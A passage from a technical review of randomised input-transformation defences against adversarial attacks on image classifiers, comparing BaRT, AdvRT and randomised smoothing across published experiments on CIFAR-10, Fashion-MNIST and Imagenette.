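A defender can also combine random transformations with adversarial training. Differentiable transformations make this practical because the attack used during training needs gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their tuned defence on examples generated by the new attack, which they shortened to 50 steps, and called the result AdvRT.

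| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| AdvRT | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

On Imagenette, adding adversarial training to the random transformations improved robustness by only 2.3 points, a gain hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 11.4 points. In a workshop version of the paper, Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that the combined defence, AdvRT, was no more robust than random transformations alone, which fits the Imagenette result. In the abstract of the final version they report "a large robustness gain", which fits only the CIFAR-10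 result.

They attribute the small gain on Imagenette to weak training examples. For an ordinary network, ten steps of PGD come close to the best known attack, but this defence needs over a thousand. After 50 steps without momentum, the new attack lowered the plain defence's accuracy only from 89% to 80%, so roughly nine in ten of the images it attacked were still classified correctly. Momentum may have improved the training attack somewhat, but the network probably still learned mostly from images that did not fool it.

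The CIFAR-10 result supports this explanation. Standard EOT came close to the best attack there, so a short attack could plausibly produce much better training examples. Training on Imagenette with 1,000-step attacks would test the explanation directly, but the researchers lacked the computing power. With ten draws per step, each training image would need 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, compared with ten in ordinary adversarial training.

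Even on CIFAR-10, AdvRT was less robust than adversarial training without random transformations. It was four points less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method and nearly six less than TRADES. The comparison is unusually fair because all four defences in the CIFAR-10 column had clean accuracies between 80% and 82%. Better training examples might close that gap. But so far the random transformations have made adversarial training slower and its results worse, because the noise that hinders attackers also makes it harder to generate the strong attacks needed for training.

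## Sequences of different lengths on small images

Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their transformations separately for each sequence length on CIFAR-10, and longer sequences generally did better under attack. Two other studies applied BaRT itself to small images without that tuning. The longest sequences were no better than shorter ones in one study and much better in the other.

### An attacker who copies the defence

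In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against an attacker who cannot see the network's weights. The attacker sends images to the defended classifier, receives only a class name for each, and uses the answers to train a copy called a substitute model. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker takes some or all of the training images and discards their true labels.
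2. The defence labels each image.
3. The attacker trains a small network on those labels.
4. For every image, the attacker makes a second version by moving each pixel by 0.1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label, and adds it to the collection.
5. The attacker repeats the labelling and training, for four rounds in all.
6. The attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defence.

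The collection doubles between rounds, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images trains the last substitute on 400,000. Mahmood and colleagues call this attack adaptive because the substitute learns from the defence's outputs. They also ran a non-adaptive version, in which the substitute learns from the true labels and the attacker never queries the defence.

This attack needs no gradient through the transformations, so it avoids the problem that weakened the 2019 tests of BaRT. Its weakness is that it relies on transfer. An image that fools a network with four convolutional layers must also fool a much larger network after the defence has transformed the image.

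Mahmood and colleagues attacked the substitute with FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, a variant of Carlini–Wagner called EAD, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds momentum to iterated FGSM. They set the budget at 0.05 (about 13/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 (about 26/255) on Fashion-MNIST.

### Rebuilding and retraining BaRT

The researchers dropped the colour space and greyscale groups for Fashion-MNIST, whose images are grey, and changed few of the other transformations. On both datasets, they rewrote wavelet denoising with fewer random settings because the original code did not work with their version of the image-processing library. When a sequence produced an image with undefined pixel values, the defence drew a new sequence. With five transformations, this happened 47 times in 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

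They first followed BaRT's ImageNet recipe, retraining a network already trained on clean images. The network classified almost 99% of the training images correctly on both datasets, but only 62.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 77.80% of the Fashion-MNIST ones, so it had largely memorised its training set. Training from scratch on transformed images raised test accuracy to 70.53% on CIFAR-10 and 80.41% on Fashion-MNIST, and they used the resulting networks in the defence.

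Both test accuracies lie between the figures for four transformations and for six or seven in the tables below, so they probably come from images with five transformations. The appendix describes no separate training for longer sequences, so, as on ImageNet, the network may never have been trained on sequences as long as ten. This would put sequences of that length at a disadvantage.

### Accuracy at each length

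The tables show accuracy in per cent when the attacker has all the training data and can query the defence. Mahmood and colleagues report differences from the undefended network's accuracy, which are converted here to absolute accuracies. For targeted attacks, any answer other than the attacker's chosen class counts as a success for the defence.

CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
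|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| FGSM | 33.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 39.1 |
| Iterated FGSM | 38.7 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| PGD | 37.4 | 54.3 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| MIM | 25.9 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.6 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 58.1 |
| EAD | 98.7 | 93.3 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 58.3 |
| FGSM, targeted | 86.6 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
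| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 86.1 | 87.2 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| PGD, targeted | 84.8 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| MIM, targeted | 77.7 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 99.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
| EAD, targeted | 99.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 94.6 | 94.4 |

Fashion-MNIST:

| Attack | No defence | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
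| FGSM | 23.4 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Iterated FGSM | 12.3 | 38.3 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| PGD | 11.8 | 37.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 39.2 |
| MIM | 11.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.1 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 70.6 |
| EAD | 93.9 | 87.7 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| FGSM, targeted | 70.7 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 52.9 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| PGD, targeted | 53.1 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
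| MIM, targeted | 46.0 | 76.4 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 99.3 | 97.8 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| EAD, targeted | 99.1 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 |

The untargeted FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and MIM rows are the most informative. On CIFAR-10, four transformations did better than one against PGD and MIM, the same against iterated FGSM and slightly worse against FGSM. Seven did worse than four in every row, and ten did worst, 6 to 9 points lower than four transformations. On Fashion-MNIST, four did better than one in every row. Six did better than four in three of the four rows, and eight did worse than six in three of the four.

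Most of the gain came from the first transformation. Against MIM on Fashion-MNIST, a single transformation drawn from the pool added 23 points, and five more added 8. With about 1,000 images per test, a difference of less than four points could easily be chance, so six may not be the best length on Fashion-MNIST. The drop from four to ten transformations on CIFAR-10 is too large and consistent to be chance.

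Mahmood and colleagues conclude that adding transformations increases security "only up to a certain point". In their example, eight transformations on Fashion-MNIST did no better than six or four. They attribute BaRT's poor results on CIFAR-10 to its loss of clean accuracy, and recommend choosing transformations separately for each dataset.

The targeted rows, which seem more favourable to long sequences, are a poor guide. With ten classes, a classifier that guesses at random outputs the attacker's chosen class only one time in ten, so it scores 90%. BaRT scores about the same at k = 10 on CIFAR-10, where it misclassifies half of the unattacked images.

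Some accuracies under attack are higher than the clean ones. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 98.6% under Carlini–Wagner but 92.8% with no attack. The researchers probably attacked only images that the classifier already got right, in which case the accuracies under attack are 100% minus the attack success rate. Adversarial accuracy over all test images would be lower, especially with longer sequences, where the classifier gets more images wrong before any attack.

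The Carlini–Wagner row is close to each version's accuracy on the selected images without an attack, because those perturbations hardly transfer from the substitute. Comparing it with the MIM row shows how many correct answers a stronger attack overturned. On CIFAR-10, MIM overturned about 57% of them at k = 1, 45% at k = 4, 39% at k = 7 and 34% at k = 10. Longer sequences made the attack less effective, but they caused so many errors even without an attack that total accuracy still fell. On Fashion-MNIST, the share overturned fell from 61% at k = 1 to 42% at k = 6, then rose to 48% at k = 8.

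### Weaker attackers

Mahmood and colleagues also limited how much of the training data the attacker had. The next table shows accuracy (%) under untargeted MIM, with Fashion-MNIST lengths in brackets where they differ. In the "no queries" rows, the attacker has all the data but uses the true labels.

| Dataset and attacker's data | No defence | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 7 (6) | k = 10 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
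| CIFAR-10, 1% | 79.3 | 89.6 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 59.7 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 39.6 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 42.6 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 25.9 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, no queries | 38.4 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 47.5 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 50.1 | 44.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 25% | 13.5 | 29.4 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
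| Fashion-MNIST, 50% | 10.7 | 30.4 | 36.5 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 75% | 11.4 | 30.9 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100% | 11.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no queries | 35.1 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

Against an attacker with 1% of the data, one transformation was best on both datasets, and the longest sequence was worse than no defence. Four or more transformations did better than one only against stronger attackers. This would be expected if a long sequence causes a fixed number of errors and helps overall only when the attack is strong enough to cause more. The longest sequence was best in only one case, Fashion-MNIST against an attacker with half the data, and by less than a point.

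### BaRT among the nine defences

Mahmood and colleagues' main finding was that seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under the adaptive attack by less than 25 percentage points, whichever attack they ran on the substitute. BaRT was one of the seven on CIFAR-10, where its largest gain was 20 points, at k = 4. On Fashion-MNIST it was one of the two exceptions, and its largest gain against untargeted attacks was 31 points, at k = 6.

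Buffer Zones was the only defence to gain more than 25 points on both datasets. It uses several networks, each with a different fixed, secret transformation, and rejects any image on which they disagree. With eight networks, it gained 67 points against MIM on CIFAR-10. Its task was easier than BaRT's, because rejecting an adversarial image counted as a success, while BaRT had to classify it correctly. Going from two networks to eight raised the gain by 17 points and the loss of clean accuracy from 8 points to 17.

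Another of the nine defences used random resizing and padding, with an extra classifier to interpret the varying outputs. Against MIM, it did about one point worse than no defence on both datasets. Mahmood and colleagues give two reasons why BaRT did better: it has many more kinds of transformation, and its designers retrain the whole network, not only the last stage. Their experiments do not test these two differences separately, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a larger pool of transformations helps.

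### White-box attacks on three lengths

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) reports very different results. They attacked BaRT on CIFAR-10 with full knowledge of the network and a budget of 8/255. Their attack, MIME, combines EOT with momentum. At each step it uses ten draws of the random transformations and halves the running total of past gradients.

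| Length | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under MIME |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| k = 5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| k = 10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

Here the longest sequence was by far the strongest, and it lowered clean accuracy by only six points compared with a single transformation. In *Beware the Black-Box*, the same change lowered it by 37 points. The main reason for the difference is probably the network. Rathbun and colleagues put BaRT in front of Big Transfer, a model trained on a much larger image collection and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Long sequences therefore don't always cause a large drop in clean accuracy on small images.

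The 43.5% figure is less reliable. MIME ran for only ten steps of 0.0031, just enough to reach the edge of the budget if every step moved a pixel in the same direction. The paper's comparison of attacks at this budget includes lower accuracies, 8.2% with five transformations (k = 5) and 23.2% with ten (k = 10). Ten transformations still give higher accuracy than five, but the gap shrinks from 28 points to 15. A longer attack might shrink it further, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand steps for their best attack on Imagenette.

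A test of whether attacks transfer between sequence lengths supports the same conclusion. Rathbun and colleagues took 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly, attacked them using one version of BaRT, and ran the attacked images through the other versions.

| Attack made against | Accuracy at k = 1 | Accuracy at k = 5 | Accuracy at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | – | 45.8% | 67.2% |
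| k = 5 | 4.3% | – | 44.4% |
| k = 10 | 18.6% | 40.0% | – |

An attack made against five transformations left BaRT with 44.4% accuracy at k = 10, almost the same as the 43.5% left by MIME made against ten. An attack made against ten transformations should be able to do better than one made against five, so the small difference suggests that MIME was far from the best attack on the longer sequence. The versions of BaRT also share most of their weaknesses, since nearly every image made to fool it at k = 5 also fooled it at k = 1.

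Rathbun and colleagues also tested BaRT on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, but only at k = 1 and k = 5. BaRT's lowest accuracy under any of their attacks was 2% with one transformation and 11% with five. Five transformations made it the most robust single defence they tested on that dataset, though 11% is very low.

### BaRT in a mixture of defences

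The main purpose of that paper was to combine defences by choosing one at random for each image. To set the probabilities, the researchers measured the accuracy of every defence under every attack and solved for the mixture with the highest worst-case accuracy. Suppose one attack reduces defence A's accuracy to 0% but leaves B's at 80%, and another does the reverse. Each defence alone has a worst case of 0%, but choosing between them by coin toss gives 40% against either attack.

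| Defence | Probability, CIFAR-10 | Probability, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT, k = 1 | 0% | 13.8% |
| BaRT, k = 5 | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| Other defences combined | 76.4% | 43.7% |

On both datasets, the mixture used BaRT with five transformations more often than BaRT with one. BaRT with ten was not a candidate because running all the attacks on it would have taken too much computation, so the mixture provides no evidence about using ten.

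The probabilities also don't measure how robust each defence is by itself. On CIFAR-10, the mixture used one undefended network 27% of the time, although an attack aimed at that network reduced its accuracy to 0%. The network was useful because attacks on the other defences often failed against it. The mixture never used BaRT at k = 1 on CIFAR-10, where the attack on k = 5 reduced its accuracy to 6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same kind of attack left its accuracy at 27%, so it could still improve the mixture.

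Choosing one defence per image in this way gave a worst-case accuracy of 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defence, an adversarially trained network. On Tiny ImageNet it gave 22%, compared with 11% for BaRT at k = 5. Mixing adds variety without transforming any one image more heavily. But each attack targeted at most two defences, so an attack on the whole mixture might reduce accuracy further.

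### Averaging out the randomness with queries

Black-box attackers can also use queries to the classifier to adjust an image directly, without training a substitute. Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out of their study, citing evidence that even a little randomness defeats them. More recent results suggest that randomness mainly increases the number of queries these attacks need.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested a defence that adds faint random noise to each CIFAR-10 image. The paper used the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it lowers the true class's lead over the others. Noise can make a bad change look good, so the attacker sends each candidate several times and averages the scores. For example, if a change lowers the lead by 0.02 and each reading has normally distributed noise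 with a standard deviation of 0.05, comparing one reading before the change with one after identifies the improvement 61% of the time. Averaging ten readings on each side raises this to 81%, and averaging 25 raises it to 92%.

The table shows the attack success rate against a ResNet-18 at a budget of about 13/255.

| Queries averaged | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 57.0% |
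| 5 | 77.4% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 74.2% |
| 25 | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 83.7% | 84.9% |

Dashtbani and colleagues summarise the success rate for averages of up to ten queries as almost 80%. Not all of the rise from 57% is due to averaging, because they limited these attacks to 1,000 steps, so an attacker who averaged ten queries could send ten times as many. In the paper's main comparison, the same attack with up to 10,000 queries and no averaging succeeded on 89.8% of images at the lower noise level and 79.0% at the higher. Averaging ten queries was no better than using the same number of queries for more steps, much as Gao and colleagues found for white-box attacks. Averaging 25 seems to have helped, but the success rate fell again with averages of 50 or 100, probably because the paper's limit of 10,000 queries then allows too few steps.

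A black-box test of a random defence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries the attacker could make and whether the attacker averaged the answers. This also applies to the substitute attack on BaRT. The attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* learned from the defence's random answers, and at k = 10 on CIFAR-10 about half of those answers are wrong on test images. Querying each training image several times and keeping the most common answer should give cleaner labels and a better substitute. Mahmood and colleagues found that querying the defence improved the attack less against BaRT than against most of the other defences, as noisy labels would cause. Their accuracies for BaRT are therefore best read as upper limits, probably loosest for the longest sequences.

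None of these studies tried averaging against BaRT, whose variation would be harder to average out than faint noise. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the variation, so scores that vary five times as much require 25 times as many queries. But a defender who averages 20 runs before answering, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, has already done much of the averaging for the attacker. A defender can block this form of the Square attack by returning only the winning class, without scores. Other attacks need only the class, but according to Dashtbani and colleagues they take thousands of queries, while score-based attacks can take dozens.

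## What retraining on transformed images does to the defence, 2022

A long sequence of transformations causes many errors on ordinary images, so BaRT's designers retrained their network to reduce them. In 2022 Gao and colleagues argued that this retraining also removes most of the protection. They had already found that many earlier random defences failed even against attacks without EOT, so they examined defences with much more randomness.

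### Invariance

A classifier F is invariant to a defence if the defence never changes its answer:

$$F(t(x;\theta)) = F(x)\quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every draw } \theta$$

A network trained only on clean photographs often changes its answer when a photograph is strongly transformed. After retraining on transformed photographs, it usually gives the same answer with and without the transformations. When the transformations don't change the answer, they can't correct a wrong one. A perturbed photograph of a cat that fools the network then still fools it after being transformed, so the attacker can ignore the transformations. In a plain-language summary of their work in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues describe retraining as teaching the model to ignore the pre-processing.

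Strictly, the equation has to hold for attacked images as well as clean ones. Retraining uses only clean images and their transformed copies, so a network's output could in principle stay the same when clean images are transformed but still change when attacked images are. Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences aim for this combination.

The F in the equation is the retrained network, so full invariance makes the defended classifier equivalent to the retrained network on its own. That network may be more or less robust than the original.

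### A one-dimensional example

Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a problem that can be solved exactly. Each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to class +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other half belong to class −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same variance. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to ε = 1, and always shifts it towards the other class.

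Without a defence, the classifier labels an input of class +1 correctly if x is above 0. This has probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label stays correct under attack only if x is above 1, which has probability 50%. By symmetry, the probabilities are the same for class −1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack, called the conditional robust accuracy here. In this case it is 50 / 84.1 = 59.4%.

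The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum x + θ has variance 2, and its mean is 2 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. The classifier still splits at 0, so it now gets half of class −1 wrong:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(0)+\Phi(\sqrt2)\big] = \tfrac12(0.500+0.921) = 71.1\%$$

$$\text{right before and after the attack} = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(-1/\sqrt2)+\Phi(1/\sqrt2)\big] = \tfrac12(0.240+0.760) = 50\%$$

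The conditional robust accuracy rises to 50 / 71.1 = 70.4%. (One line of the *Appendix* to the paper prints 67.7%, but the formula gives 70.4%, as does a later line.)

Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and conditional robust accuracy falls to 65.8%. If the defender then takes a majority vote over many draws, the randomness cancels out and the classifier again outputs the sign of x.

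| Classifier | Invariance | Clean accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Defended | 75.0% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Defended and retrained | 81.8% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Gao and colleagues define invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one. They do not print the values, which come from integrating their formula.

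For example, an attacker might move an input of class +1 from x = 0.5 to x = −0.5. Before retraining, the defended classifier labels the moved input correctly if θ is above 0.5, which happens 69.1% of the time. After retraining, θ has to be above 1.5, which happens 30.9% of the time. A majority vote over many draws of θ is then almost certain to give the wrong class, as the undefended classifier does.

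The defence pushes every input towards class +1, so the 69.1% comes with lower accuracy on class −1. Before retraining, the classifier correctly labels an unattacked class −1 input at −0.5 only 30.9% of the time.

### Counting every input

Like attack success rate, conditional robust accuracy can improve just because a classifier makes more mistakes without an attack. Gao and colleagues do not compare the four classifiers by the share of all inputs they classify correctly both before and after the attack. The table below makes that comparison, using their formulas in a separate calculation that includes two more attack budgets.

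| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Defended | 71.1% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 24.0% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

At ε = 1, the paper's budget, the share is 50% for all four classifiers. On average, the defence saves no extra inputs and retraining loses none. The rise from 59.4% to 70.4% comes entirely from a smaller denominator.

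With the smaller budget, the defence lowers accuracy, and retraining and voting each recover some of the loss. With the larger budget, the defence raises accuracy, and retraining removes part of the gain. At ε = 2 the undefended classifier does much worse than random guessing, which would score 50% at any budget. The noise helps by making the classifier's answers more random, which brings its accuracy closer to 50%.

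More randomness exaggerates the effect. If the defender raises the standard deviation of θ from 1 to 3 and retrains, then at ε = 1 clean accuracy falls from 76.0% to 62.4%, while the share of inputs classified correctly both before and after the attack stays at 50%. Conditional robust accuracy therefore rises from 65.8% to 80.1%, and it approaches 100% as the noise grows without limit and the classifier becomes useless. So a fall in attack success as a defence gets more random is weak evidence of robustness unless clean accuracy stays about the same.

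### Theorem 1

Gao and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem. It states that as the defended classifier becomes more invariant in order to regain clean accuracy, the robustness that the defence provides strictly decreases. The theorem keeps the two classes from the example and makes four assumptions:

- The only defence is to add θ to the input, and the classifier answers with the sign of x + θ − b, where b is its boundary.
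- Retraining can change only b.
- The defender takes a majority vote only after retraining, and over a large number of draws.
- θ has mean 1 and variance 1, and ε = 1.

The proof differentiates invariance, clean accuracy and conditional robust accuracy with respect to b. As b approaches 1, the first two rise and the third falls, reaching their maximum and minimum values at b = 1. A majority vote then removes the remaining noise, which further raises invariance and clean accuracy and lowers conditional robust accuracy.

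The last of these quantities shows how much depends on the denominator. If Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, conditional robust accuracy is

$$\text{Rob}(b)=\frac{\Psi(b-1)+\Psi(1-b)}{\Psi(b)+\Psi(2-b)}$$

The numerator is 1 for every b, because its two terms are the probabilities of complementary events, and the denominator is twice the clean accuracy. So under the theorem's assumptions, robustness falls only because clean accuracy rises. Gao and colleagues say the argument holds for any fixed ε, and the conditional measure also falls at ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. But at ε = 0.5, retraining raises the share of all inputs that survive.

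The theorem also leaves out most of what makes BaRT hard to attack. In one dimension there is only one direction towards the other class, so every random draw points the attacker the same way, and the theorem cannot represent a defence that works by making gradients point in different directions. It does not cover the number of transformations, or networks whose weights change during retraining in more complicated ways than a shifted boundary.

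Even the benefit of retraining depends on the noise having mean 1. If the mean were 0, the boundary would already be in the best place and retraining would do nothing. The theorem illustrates how the trade-off could arise, but the argument that it affects real defences depends on the experiments.

### BaRT before and after retraining

For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of clean Imagenette images correctly. They chose six transformations from BaRT: random noise, Gaussian blur, median blur, swirl, reduced colour precision and the Fourier perturbation. At each length k, the defence applied the first k on this list, in random order and with random settings. At k = 1 it always added noise, and at k = 6 it applied all six to every image, varying only their order and settings.

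Each defence was tested on 1,000 images, first with the original network and then after 30 epochs of retraining on images that the defence had transformed. Retraining took 18 minutes for one or two transformations and three hours for six. The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It ran for 200 steps with a budget of 8/255 and without EOT, and used the identity function in place of transformations without a usable gradient. The defended classifier took a majority vote over 500 runs.

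Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the success rate of both targeted and untargeted attacks to nearly 100%. Measurements during retraining showed that most of the robustness was lost before clean accuracy had fully recovered, so stopping early would not have kept both.

The choice of denominator can't explain the result after retraining. If an untargeted attack succeeds on nearly all of the images that a classifier gets right, the classifier's adversarial accuracy is close to zero whichever denominator is used. This is strong evidence that up to six of BaRT's transformations, with retraining, give almost no protection on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues' rebuilt BaRT kept 25% accuracy at twice the budget, but with ten transformations and against a much shorter attack.

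It is less clear that the original network was really robust before retraining. Gao and colleagues say the comparison is fair because the attack was the same both times, but the same attack can be weaker against one network than another. A network that reacts strongly to the transformations probably gives noisier gradients, and this attack did not average them within a step. The appendix offers some support for this. Perturbations made against networks trained on heavier noise were smoother, and Gao and colleagues conclude that training for invariance also smooths the gradient.

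Retraining may therefore have made the attack easier, as well as weakening the defence. The later ImageNet results for BaRT, apparently obtained without retraining, support this, since an attack with EOT left very little accuracy at half the budget used in the 2022 experiment. The original network in that experiment might also have failed against a stronger attack, in which case retraining removed little real robustness.

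Gao and colleagues compare the same defence before and after retraining for each number of transformations. The experiment was not meant to show whether six transformations are better than one, and they note that the transformations can interfere with one another.

### The same test with Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise is a cleaner test because the standard deviation σ sets the amount of randomness and every step has an exact gradient. Gao and colleagues varied σ from 0.10 to 0.50 on Imagenette, with pixel values from 0 to 1. When σ was 0.3 or more, the targeted attack almost never worked on the original network. It worked much more often after retraining, although the defence did not fail as completely as BaRT had.

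The appendix gives exact figures for CIFAR-10. The attack was targeted, with 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, before retraining | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before retraining | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
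| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The zeros in the "before" column are not evidence of useful robustness. At σ = 0.5, the original network classified only 12.3% of unattacked images correctly, when guessing would get 10%. A network that gave every image the same label would also have a targeted success rate of 0%, unless that label was the target. Retraining took away nothing valuable, since it turned a useless classifier into a working one, although the attacker could then sometimes make it predict the target label.

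Among the retrained networks, the attack's success rate fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased, while clean accuracy fell by 27 points. Strong noise therefore seems to give some protection even after retraining. How much is unclear, because the attack was targeted and a longer one might succeed more often. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each and 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each, although both used 1,000 gradient computations.

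### Randomised smoothing

Gao and colleagues exempt randomised smoothing, another use of Gaussian noise, from their criticism. This method, developed around 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. It then calculates a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art for certifying robustness, because it works on large networks of any architecture.

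*Position* (2025) gives the certified distance as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class under noise, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. If the network becomes more consistent and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 1.16.

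Here invariance to the noise makes the guarantee stronger, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. The one-dimensional example helps to resolve this by showing that the noise is used to measure robustness the classifier already has and doesn't add any. For an input at x = 0.5 and noise with σ = 1, the final classifier outputs +1 in 69.1% of noisy runs and −1 in the rest. The formula then gives a certified distance of exactly 0.5, which is the input's original distance from the boundary.

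With a real network, training on noisy images also changes the network, and this change is very useful for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods with and without such training on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 0.5, a method using Laplace noise certified 55.7% of images with the training and 10.6% without it. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. At a distance of 3.0, the training no longer helped that method (6.4% with it, 7.1% without), but it still helped a method using uniform noise (29.2% with it, 9.1% without).

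Full invariance makes the random defence redundant, but these results show that the retrained network is not necessarily as fragile as the original. Gao and colleagues' attack on Imagenette suggests that BaRT's retraining provides very little of this benefit.

The guarantees also cover only small perturbations compared with the attacks above. The distance in the formula is the L2 length of the whole perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values, changes each value by 0.4/255. On CIFAR-10, the change is about 3/255. An attack that changes every value in the ImageNet picture by 8/255 has a length of 12.2.

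*LipNeXt* (2026) adds that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and can wrongly certify an image, usually with a probability below 0.1%. The formula above applies only to added Gaussian noise, so it gives no guarantee for a defence that swirls or compresses the image.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that random transformations can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can send only a few queries. An attacker with more queries may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and average over them on a copy of the defence.

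### Defences that skip retraining

If retraining is the problem, a defender might leave it out. The 2021 workshop paper *Anti-Adversarial Input with Self-Ensemble Model Transformations* recommends this because the owner of a deployed classifier may no longer have the training data. Rounds, Henry and Duskin left the network unchanged and averaged its logits over 25 randomly transformed copies of each image. They tuned the strength of the transformations so that the network gave an adversarial image the same label as the clean original.

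The test covered ten ImageNet classes and used only adversarial images that had fooled the undefended network, so accuracy on those images was 0% without the defence.

| Network and transformation | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Accuracy on adversarial images |
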